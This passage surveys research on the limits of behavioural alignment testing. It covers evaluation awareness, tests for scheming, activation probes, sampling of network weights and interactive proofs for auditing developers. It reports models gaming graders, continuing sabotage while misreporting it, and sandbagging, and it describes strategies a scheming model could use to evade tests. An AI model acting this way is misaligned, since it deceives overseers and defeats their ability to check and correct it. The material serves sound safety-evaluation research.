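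Brown and colleagues found that tests based on preferences between routes classified every robot correctly on random grids. In a driving simulator, they first had to learn the human's reward function from that person's preferences. With a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. The "robots" in the simulator were sets of reward weights, so they met the tests' assumptions by construction.

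### When the assumptions fail

Rationality, like linearity in the linearity test, links a few answers to behaviour everywhere else. Brown and colleagues prove that without rationality, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because even a robot that acts at random might happen to choose well every time. In that case, the tester can again only bound how often the robot chooses badly.

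Nobody knows how well rationality describes a language model. *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming* notes a common intuition that a "big kludge of heuristics" differs importantly from a cleaner, more rational agent, but says people are often unclear about how. One practical difference is that a bundle of habits may have no single set of weights on its goals to infer. An assistant might put honesty first in conversation and finishing the job first when it writes code, in which case questions about conversation would reveal nothing about its priorities in coding.

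The assumption of known features fails if the robot's score depends on something the tester has not thought of. Suppose the garden robot also scores each step near a cat at 100. Neither question mentions a cat, so the robot passes, but it later follows a cat through the flower beds. Brown and colleagues call shared features their biggest assumption. They point to robots that detect when their own features cannot explain a person's instructions and ask about what is missing. Such robots can learn about features they lack, but this does not help a tester who has overlooked a feature the robot uses.

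Finally, the robot has to answer as if nothing depended on the test. Suppose it is indifferent to flowers but wants to reach the house, and knows that its owner will scrap it if it fails. It can be perfectly rational and still say that it prefers the long way, because it must pass the test to reach the house, so its answers no longer reveal anything about f.

### Two models with the same results

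Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, another version of *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, turns this problem into a theorem with three premises:

1. The tester observes the model in only a finite set of situations.
2. The model's behaviour can depend on a signal that differs between tests and real use, such as the wording of its instructions.
3. Two models with different goals behave identically in every tested situation, but differently in some other situation.

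Every possible set of test results is then equally probable for both models, so no test of this kind can tell them apart.

The proof is short because the premise that two such models exist is already close to the conclusion, as in Agarwal's theorem about evidence. The conclusion would follow even without the signal, but the signal matters because a difference that depends on it could be absent from every test and present in almost every real conversation. This is the worst case of the self-driving car problem, where r_test is zero and r_dep is close to one.

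Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. One always avoids the lava. The other does so only when it sees plenty of guardrails, and otherwise takes risky short cuts. Every test layout has guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. In 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

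Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to print a label meaning "refuse" when its instructions described an evaluation and one meaning "comply" when they described deployment. It followed this rule on every new prompt. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions but kept their meaning, it printed the right label in only 16% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. About 1,500 examples were enough to teach the rule, and Santos-Grueiro argues from this that a natural bias towards simple behaviour will not reliably prevent such switching. But the training rewarded the switching, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn it when taught.

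The theorem shows that behavioural tests cannot certify a network's goals unless some assumption rules out a misaligned network that behaves the same way in those tests. Tests can still certify a network's failure rate if the tester samples from real use, because no signal then distinguishes testing from deployment.

Between these extremes, the similarity of tests to real use limits how far behaviour can differ. Suppose a model misbehaves more often in use than in tests, by a difference D. Show someone a transcript that is equally likely to come from either, and have them guess "use" if the model misbehaved and "test" if it did not. They will be right with probability (1 + D)/2. So if even the best possible guesser is right only a share a of the time,

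D ≤ 2a − 1.

Santos-Grueiro proves a similar limit, based on how much information the signal carries. If a, the accuracy of the best possible guesser, is 62%, the misbehaviour rate can be at most 24 percentage points higher in use than in testing. Guaranteeing a difference below one point requires a below 50.5%. Testers cannot establish that a is low, because they can measure only the accuracy of particular guessers, and a better one might exist.

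### Does a goal matter if it never shows?

A goal that never affects what a model does, in any situation it will ever meet, cannot make its actions dangerous. Similarly, a shop loses nothing if its cashier is honest only because of a camera that never fails. Hidden goals matter for safety because circumstances may change. They may also matter after further training, since two models with identical outputs can learn different things from the same examples.

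A tester can therefore often turn a claim about a model's goals into a prediction about how it will behave in changed circumstances, then test the prediction by changing them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) for models that may be trying to please their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to please it behaves just like one that cares about the developers' intentions.

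Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, which suggests that training had made the model more sensitive to what the grader rewards. With about 300 runs for each figure, sampling error is far too small to explain the difference.

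This method requires more than black-box access, because the tester must be able to retrain the model, and the results describe the retrained copies. It also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Models can also recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues quote one model that sides with users because it expects graders to reward that. When GPT-5.5 faced a conflict between users and a grader, it concluded that this was a test and did what the users preferred.

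### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness here means only the ability to tell tests from real use. Santos-Grueiro defines it as behaviour that depends on the difference. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, includes adapting to the difference as well as detecting it in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). A change in behaviour needs separate evidence, because a model that recognises a test might have behaved the same way without recognising it.

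In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often models cheated on a task that tempted them to, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Both models had the same information, but only the newer one clearly acted on it. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, obvious tests will make the newer model look much more honest than it is.

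The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied the recognition itself. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They built a simulator in which one language model plays the user and the computer for the model under test. They compared the simulator's transcripts with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

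A model might recognise a test from its environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, or from the task itself. To separate these two possibilities, Souly and colleagues summarised the tasks in the real records and ran them again in the simulator. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test. The best model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The simulator was therefore fairly convincing on ordinary tasks, though the models judged only finished transcripts from one organisation.

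All the models that made these comparisons still identified the sabotage scenarios as tests more readily, often because the stakes were unusually high. Better simulation of users and tools cannot remove that clue. If real assistants also did such high-stakes work, models would have the same suspicion in real use, and it would no longer distinguish testing from real use.

Souly and colleagues also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test unprompted. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.5 did so in 17% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36%. GPT-5 never did, but the testers could not see its reasoning. Models that mentioned a test often went on to treat the situation as real, so a mention doesn't necessarily mean the model believed it was being tested. The simulator could also rewind and retry when a model became suspicious, so the final version of a conversation tends to contain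 less suspicion than the full record.

They found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but all the flagged cases that people checked were false alarms. UK AISI's follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, also reports no spontaneous sabotage by four newer Claude models across 297 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent draws from real research work, this result would certify a sabotage rate below about 1%. But the testers built them by hand from a few elements, and all four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked.

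The same follow-up also gave models the record of a sabotage attempt already under way, presented as their own. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. When the record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its account to the user disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These results show what a model may do once sabotage is under way, but not how often it would begin sabotage itself.

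Developers increasingly report measurements of test awareness taken from inside the model. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of a report by Anthropic, in about 29% of transcripts Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. Clear signs of awareness appeared only internally in 6.5% of conversational turns, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Someone reading only the text would have noticed awareness in about one in seven of the turns with clear signs of it.

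For the newer Mythos 5.2, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a different measure, the share of transcripts in which awareness appears to shape a concrete choice. This share was 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The measure comes closer to capturing changed behaviour, but cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the changes are or whether they make the model look better or worse.

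Some testers now treat a model's recognition of a test as a reason to withhold a conclusion. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's decision not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder, because the model so often said that it was in a test. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Meta's Muse Spark, assessed in May 2026, as having the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed. Two months later, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. This finding is about relative risk, and it is less reassuring if all the models can recognise the tests.

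### Can clean tests count against scheming?

A scheming model has harmful goals and tries to get round its developers' safety measures. Buck Shlegeris argues in Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* (2024) that searching for bad behaviour might expose such a model, but cannot provide very strong evidence that a model is not scheming.

Shlegeris imagines a developer who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. The developer wants a procedure that blocks 95% of scheming models and only 10% of others. Such a procedure would pass 90% of models that are not scheming and 5% of those that are, so a pass would be 18 times as likely for a model that is not scheming. Shlegeris thinks that behavioural tests might achieve a ratio of 2, in which case a pass would lower the probability of scheming from 20% to 11%. With a ratio of 18, a pass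 would lower it to 1.4%.

The likelihood ratio for a clean result depends mainly on whether a scheming model would have hidden. Let c be the chance that it would hide successfully in every test, however many there are. If it does not hide, suppose each test independently exposes it with probability d. Its chance of passing n tests is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − d)ⁿ.

If a model that is not scheming always passes, dividing 1 by this number gives the likelihood ratio. With an initial probability of 20% and d at 5%, the probability that the model is scheming falls as follows:

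| Chance of hiding in every test (c) | After 10 clean tests | After 100 clean tests | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 0.15% | 0% |
| 5% | 13% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 17% | 11% | 11% |
| 95% | 20% | 19% | 19% |

More tests help only until the chance of hiding, c, dominates the remaining probability. If c is 50%, even a billion clean tests cannot bring that probability below 11%. Lowering c to 5% reduces it far more than adding tests does.

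Shlegeris describes two ways a model could hide misbehaviour from tests. It could misbehave only when its situation would be too hard to fake, for example when its context contains a million words of files, results and research papers from after its release. Or it could misbehave so rarely that tests would probably miss it. Suppose a developer runs a million tests before a billion uses, and the model misbehaves at random once in 100 million runs. It has a 1% chance of getting caught in testing and is almost certain to misbehave in use. This second strategy works even if the model cannot tell tests from real use, so realistic tests do not prevent it. The strategy fails if the model will have only a few chances to do serious harm.

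Honest models can also fail these tests, because they make odd mistakes and a determined attacker can make almost any model behave badly. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* warns against reporting a single scheming rate on its own, since the errors in cheap automated measures do not average out, and they become visible only when a person reads the transcripts. If the tests also fail many honest models, a pass is weaker evidence of honesty than it appears in the table.

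One reply is that a model needs skill to hide its goals. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) propose five tests of whether a model can get round oversight and eleven of whether it understands its own situation. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, and none of the models they tested showed worrying levels of either ability. This argument doesn't require the model to have good goals, but it weakens as models improve. A model might also fail on purpose, and Apollo found evidence that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed in tests.

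Passing every test can still be informative if a scheming model is imperfect at telling tests from real use. Suppose such a model mistakes one test in 20 for real use and exposes itself in half of those cases. It has an 8% chance of getting through 100 tests, so passing them all would lower the probability of scheming from 20% to 2%. The model could avoid these slips by treating every doubtful case as a test, but it would then also behave well in many real situations. More realistic tests force it to choose between exposing itself and passing up real opportunities to misbehave.

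Tom Davidson is more optimistic than Shlegeris, and expects evidence of scheming to appear if scheming exists. He argues that even if weak schemers behave well to avoid suspicion, developers can use them to design better tests for the next generation. A later model would then have to be much more capable than the earlier one to defeat, on its first attempt, a test that the earlier one had spent a long time designing. This plan depends on the earlier models doing the work honestly. Shlegeris warns that a scheming model asked to write test inputs might plant clues in them, so developers may have to rely on other, weaker models.

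On current evidence, Shlegeris is probably right that clean behavioural tests alone cannot justify a ratio near 20 for the most capable models. The UK institute's sabotage scenarios are still recognisable, and no one has shown that c is small. For a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, Shlegeris prefers evidence that the model is incapable of serious harm or that safeguards would contain it. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn, Shlegeris and colleagues (2024) sketch how developers could build such a case.

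Bad results can directly change a developer's risk assessment. In its safety report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. It attributes this change, also discussed in its August 2026 Risk Report, to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Developers could try to estimate c by training models to scheme and counting how many pass the tests. But a model trained to scheme may hide it less skilfully than one that learned to scheme by itself, and Shlegeris doubts that anyone could extrapolate from one to the other with enough confidence. Developers could avoid having to invent convincing inputs by testing on real ones throughout deployment, but a model that waits for one decisive opportunity may do its damage before those tests reveal anything.

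## What evidence beyond outputs adds

A tester who sees only outputs cannot rule out a model that behaves well only in tests. Reading the model's activations or weights might help, and so might evidence from the developer that the tester can check. Each can reduce the work of testing, but some of the apparent reduction comes from extra data or assumptions that would help a tester who sees only outputs just as much.

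### Probing activations

A probe is a small program that reads a network's activations and guesses whether something is true of the input. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* analyses a probe that guesses whether an input contains a trigger. Its sensitivity is the share of trigger inputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other inputs that it leaves alone. Its quality is

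gamma = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses at random.

The tester runs the probe on inputs from real use to estimate r_dep, the share that contain the trigger, and corrects for the probe's errors in the same way as for a judge's. Judged test outputs then give one failure rate for inputs with the trigger and another for inputs without it. Weighting these two rates by r_dep and 1 − r_dep gives the failure rate in use. According to the paper's theorem, the result is within epsilon of the truth with probability at least 1 − alpha if the tester has at least

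18 ln(12/alpha) / (gamma² epsilon²)

inputs from deployment and as many from testing. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, gamma is 0.8. For a tolerance of 1 percentage point and an alpha of 5%, the tester needs about 1.54 million inputs of each kind.

But a tester who can sample inputs from deployment doesn't need a probe. Running the model on 18,445 of them and judging the outputs gives the same tolerance and confidence, whereas the theorem requires 53 times as many inputs even with a perfect probe. The deployment sample closes the gap between testing and use. The probe only spares the tester from judging the outputs in that sample, which could still be valuable if privacy rules stop people from reading users' conversations.

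The theorem's proof also contains a mistake. Suppose 10% of inputs contain the trigger, both in testing and in use, and the model fails on exactly those. With the same probe, half of the flagged inputs are false alarms, so the model fails on only half of them. The paper's correction turns this 50% into an estimated failure rate of 56% for inputs with the trigger, when the true rate is 100%. For inputs without the trigger, it gives −5%. The estimate of the overall failure rate therefore converges to 1.2%, not the true 10%, as the tester collects more samples.

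The tester can fix this by counting flagged failures as a share of all inputs rather than of flagged inputs. But the corrected method divides by the trigger's share of test inputs, so when triggers are rare in testing, it needs far more test inputs than the formula gives. The tester must also know the probe's sensitivity, and measuring that requires known examples of the trigger.

When such examples exist, a tester can use a probe to choose which outputs to judge. If a trigger appears in one input in 10,000, the tester has to judge 29,956 random outputs to have a 95% chance of including the trigger. Among inputs flagged by the 90% probe, about one in 1,100 contains the trigger, so the tester has to judge only 3,330 outputs for the same chance. If the probe's specificity were 99.9%, 35 would be enough. In both cases, the tester still has to run the probe on more than 30,000 inputs.

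### Probes for evaluation awareness

The most worrying trigger is a sign that the model is in real use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes to distinguish testing from deployment in Llama 3.3 70B. They averaged the model's activations in each type of context and used the difference between the averages as a direction. The probe measures how far a new prompt's activations point in that direction. They set the cut-off to maximise gamma.

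Given one random prompt of each kind, the best probe ranked the pair correctly 83% of the time. The probe used for further work, which generalised better to other datasets, scored 82%, compared with 58% for a classifier that used only the prompt's length. If the scores for each kind of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, 83% corresponds to a gamma of about 0.5. This is clearly better than chance but far too weak to certify anything about rare triggers.

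The chosen probe classified 94% of prompts as tests in a dataset about deliberate underperformance, and 100% in a dataset about insider trading. It classified 37% as tests in a dataset of shorter and more realistic situations. Some of these results may reflect the prompts' style more than the model's awareness of being tested, since the probe also tended to mistake real users' maths questions for tests when they resembled benchmark problems.

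A probe can show that activations carry information about testing without showing that the model acts on it. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 59% to 16%. Adding the probes' directions to its activations recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Individual features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable parts, recovered up to 25%. One of the more effective features represented Japanese emoticons, so a recovery is weak evidence that a feature has anything to do with testing. Adding a line about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83% and needs only black-box access.

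Probes can also fail when a model's activations are unusual. Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which researchers found activations that safety probes failed to flag, even though the model still produced harmful output. A negative probe result therefore can't rule out a trigger, just as reading the weights can't rule out a white-box undetectable backdoor.

### Sampling weights

The weights of a network determine its output on every input, including inputs that nobody would think of testing. Czumaj and Sohler ask what a tester can learn from a small random sample of the weights. Their basic network has n yes-or-no inputs, one hidden layer of m units and one output. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The network outputs 1 if the weighted sum of the hidden units' values is positive, and 0 otherwise. If an output of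 1 means failure, a network that never fails outputs 0 on every input.

Deciding exactly whether a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard. Without ReLU it would be easy, because each input would raise or lower the total by a fixed amount, and a tester could check each input separately. With ReLU, the effect of one input depends on the others. Suppose each input represents which of two teams a person joins. Two hidden units can detect whether a given pair of people is split up, and the output can count the split pairs and compare the count with a target. Deciding whether this network ever outputs 1 then means deciding whether any division into teams splits enough pairs, which is the NP-hard problem max-cut.

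Czumaj and Sohler therefore relax the question by measuring distance in both weights and inputs. A network is (epsilon, delta)-close to always outputting 0 if changing at most a fraction epsilon of the weights in each layer can produce a network that outputs 1 on at most a fraction delta of inputs. Otherwise it is (epsilon, delta)-far. The tester must accept networks that always output 0 and reject networks that are far, each with probability at least 1 − alpha.

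Their tester picks some inputs and hidden units at random, reads only the weights that connect them, and checks whether this small network, with a suitable adjustment at the output, ever outputs 1. The proof shows that a far network has some input on which its total is not just positive but very large, of order epsilon × n × m. A total that large still shows up in a random sample of the network. The adjustment keeps sampling error from causing false alarms in networks that always output 0. The number of weights it reads is of order

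ln²(1/(epsilon × alpha)) / epsilon⁶,

which doesn't depend on the size of the network. It isn't small, though, since 1/epsilon⁶ is already a million when epsilon is 0.1.

This can detect problems that black-box sampling would miss. Delta can be as small as e^(−n/16), and Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that their tester rejects but that output 1 so rarely that finding a case with random inputs would take exponentially long. But an accepted network may fail almost all the time. Suppose one hidden unit responds to every input and alone determines the output. The network then outputs 1 unless every input is "no". Changing a single weight would make it always output 0, so it counts as close to a network that does, and a small sample of a large network would probably miss that unit. Czumaj and Sohler prove that every network of this kind is close either to one that always outputs 0 or to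 one that outputs 1 on everything except the all-"no" input. For safety, a failure rate would usually be much more informative than this distance.

The result also depends on treating all inputs as equally likely. In a distribution-free version, where delta is measured under an unknown distribution, the number of queries must grow almost in proportion to n. In the simplest version of the proof, the bad networks contain a hidden matching of inputs into pairs. A tester that looks at far fewer than √n inputs will probably never see both members of a pair. Hiding larger groups raises the bound to n^(1 − 1/k) for any constant k.

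Czumaj and Sohler extend their tester to networks with several layers and outputs, but still only for near-constant functions, such as always outputting 0. A language model contains layers like these, but it also has attention, which lets each token draw on others, and its inputs are texts, which are very different from random strings of yes-or-no answers. Nobody has a comparable tester for a rule such as "never give dangerous instructions".

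### Checking an untrusted developer's evidence

A developer usually has more data and computing power than an outside auditor, but also a reason to exaggerate. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, study how an auditor could use the developer's work without trusting it. They call the developer the prover and the auditor the verifier. The prover proposes a model h from a known class, such as all filters of a certain form, and tries to convince the verifier that h is nearly the best in that class:

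error rate of h ≤ lowest error rate in the class + epsilon.

They call this PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning. A protocol needs two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the prover is honest, the verifier ends up with a nearly best model with probability at least 1 − alpha.
- **Soundness:** whatever the prover does, with probability at least 1 − alpha the verifier either rejects or ends up with a nearly best model.

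The verifier can estimate h's error rate by ordinary sampling. The other side of the inequality, the lowest error rate in the class, is harder to establish. Without it, the verifier can't judge h, because an error rate of 15% could be close to the best in the class or far from it. If the verifier already knows that some model in the class makes no errors, it only needs to test h.

One of their protocols works for thresholds. Suppose a filter gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks those at or above a threshold. The developer proposes a threshold of 0.5, which gets 12% of requests wrong, and wants to show that no other threshold would do much better. As evidence, the developer claims that 6% of all requests are harmful but score below 0.5, and another 6% are harmless but score 0.5 or more. Any threshold below 0.5 would block all of the second group, and any threshold of 0.5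 or higher would let all of the first group through. Every threshold therefore gets at least 6% of requests wrong.

The auditor only has to check three percentages, and can estimate all three to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence from about 24,000 random requests with trustworthy labels. Goldwasser and colleagues call this evidence a certificate of loss. It shows only that the proposed threshold makes at most about twice as many errors as the best one, so the protocol achieves a weaker version of the guarantee above.

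A certificate barely reduces the data the auditor needs when the filter has a single threshold, but it helps much more when the filter has a separate threshold for each of d topics. Learning all d thresholds takes on the order of d samples. With a certificate for every topic, the auditor needs only about √d, ignoring logarithms and the effect of epsilon. When d is 10,000, that is around 100 samples instead of 10,000. The auditor tests whether the developer's whole table of percentages fits the sample, rather than estimating each percentage separately.

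In another protocol, the verifier needs the right answers for inputs it chooses but can only draw random examples. It asks the prover for those answers and hides among its questions some it can already answer from its sample. A prover who lies often will probably get one of these wrong.

### How much a prover can save

Not every class allows a saving, since Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class for which verification takes about as many samples as learning. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that for any class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d labelled samples, so the saving is at most quadratic. Their proof compares labels chosen by coin toss with labels that follow some fixed rule in the class. The best model is wrong half the time in the first case and never in the second, but the verifier can't distinguish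 the two cases until it draws the same input twice. With d equally likely inputs, that takes about √d draws, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday.

That argument doesn't apply if the labels always follow a fixed rule. In that setting, Gur, Jahanara and colleagues show in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class if the honest prover has unlimited computing power. They take this as a sign that the model becomes trivial without limits on the prover, and most work in the field requires an efficient prover.

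*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) explains more generally when a prover helps. The prover sends the verifier a full description of the data distribution, and the verifier checks only whether any model in the class has a noticeably different error rate under the description than under the real data. If none does, the verifier can compute the best model from the description. For classes made of k intervals on a line, this takes on the order of √k/epsilon² samples, which is the best possible. For k separate boxes in several dimensions, the paper's bound grows like k^(6/7), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is only slightly less than learning needs.

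All these protocols require the auditor and the developer to exchange messages or at least share a distribution. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a certificate that a developer can publish with a model and any user can check on their own data. The certificate lists the answers to every statistical query the training algorithm made, such as which way to adjust the weights at each step. The developer needs on the order of √k samples to answer k queries reliably, because each query depends on earlier answers. A user sees the whole list at once, so the number of samples they need grows only with ln k, as in the Bonferroni correction for a list of models fixed in advance. The check fails if the user's data differ from the developer's in a way that matters to the algorithm. However, the user must repeat the algorithm's steps, which would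 take a lot of computation for a large model.

### From "nearly the best" to a failure rate

A model that is nearly the best in its class may still be unsafe. If every filter in the class lets through at least 10% of attacks, PAC verification can certify one that lets through 10%. It can also accept a filter that makes few errors overall but misses the most dangerous requests. For a language model, nobody can show that training finds nearly the best setting of the weights. Mutreja and Shafer therefore also define a version in which the model only has to do about as well as a particular training algorithm would on average. This version also compares the model only with other models and sets no limit on harm.

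*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) instead uses a prover to verify a model's failure rate directly. In its simplest protocol, the auditor draws random inputs, the developer runs the model on them and reports a verdict for each output, and the auditor rechecks a random sample of the verdicts. Suppose the auditor sends 18,445 inputs. If the developer has falsified at least 1% of the verdicts, rechecking 299 of them has a 95% chance of exposing a false one. If all 299 are correct, the reported failure rate is within 2 percentage points of the truth, with a total error probability of at most 10%.

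The auditor therefore evaluates 299 outputs instead of 18,445, but still has to collect all 18,445 inputs. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can greatly reduce the number of inputs when the failure rate is well away from 0 and 1. The developer's help is much less useful when failures are rare. Certifying a failure rate below 1% takes 299 clean tests without a developer, and ruling out that 1% of the developer's verdicts are false takes the same number.

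If a public program generates the inputs, obtaining them also takes the auditor less work. Everyone can derive the same inputs from a random number that nobody controls, such as a lottery result drawn after the developer has fixed the model. The developer then evaluates the model once on those inputs, and any number of auditors can each recheck a few hundred outputs. The certificate covers only the distribution of inputs that the program generates, as with the conversations that Lumos generates.

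The auditor and the developer may also judge the same answer differently, especially on questions of harm. If they disagree on an average of 1% of answers, Couteau and colleagues' protocols can't distinguish failure rates less than 2 percentage points apart. Their guarantees also don't cover a developer who changes the model after seeing the inputs, so the auditor needs some other way to confirm that the developer hasn't changed it.

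### Access for outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, test some of their models before release. For a statistical certificate, the most valuable permission would be to draw random inputs from real traffic, since that removes the difference between testing and use. If the evaluator could also choose which of the company's own verdicts to recheck, and confirm that the tested model is the one in service, it could rely on far more tests than it could run alone.
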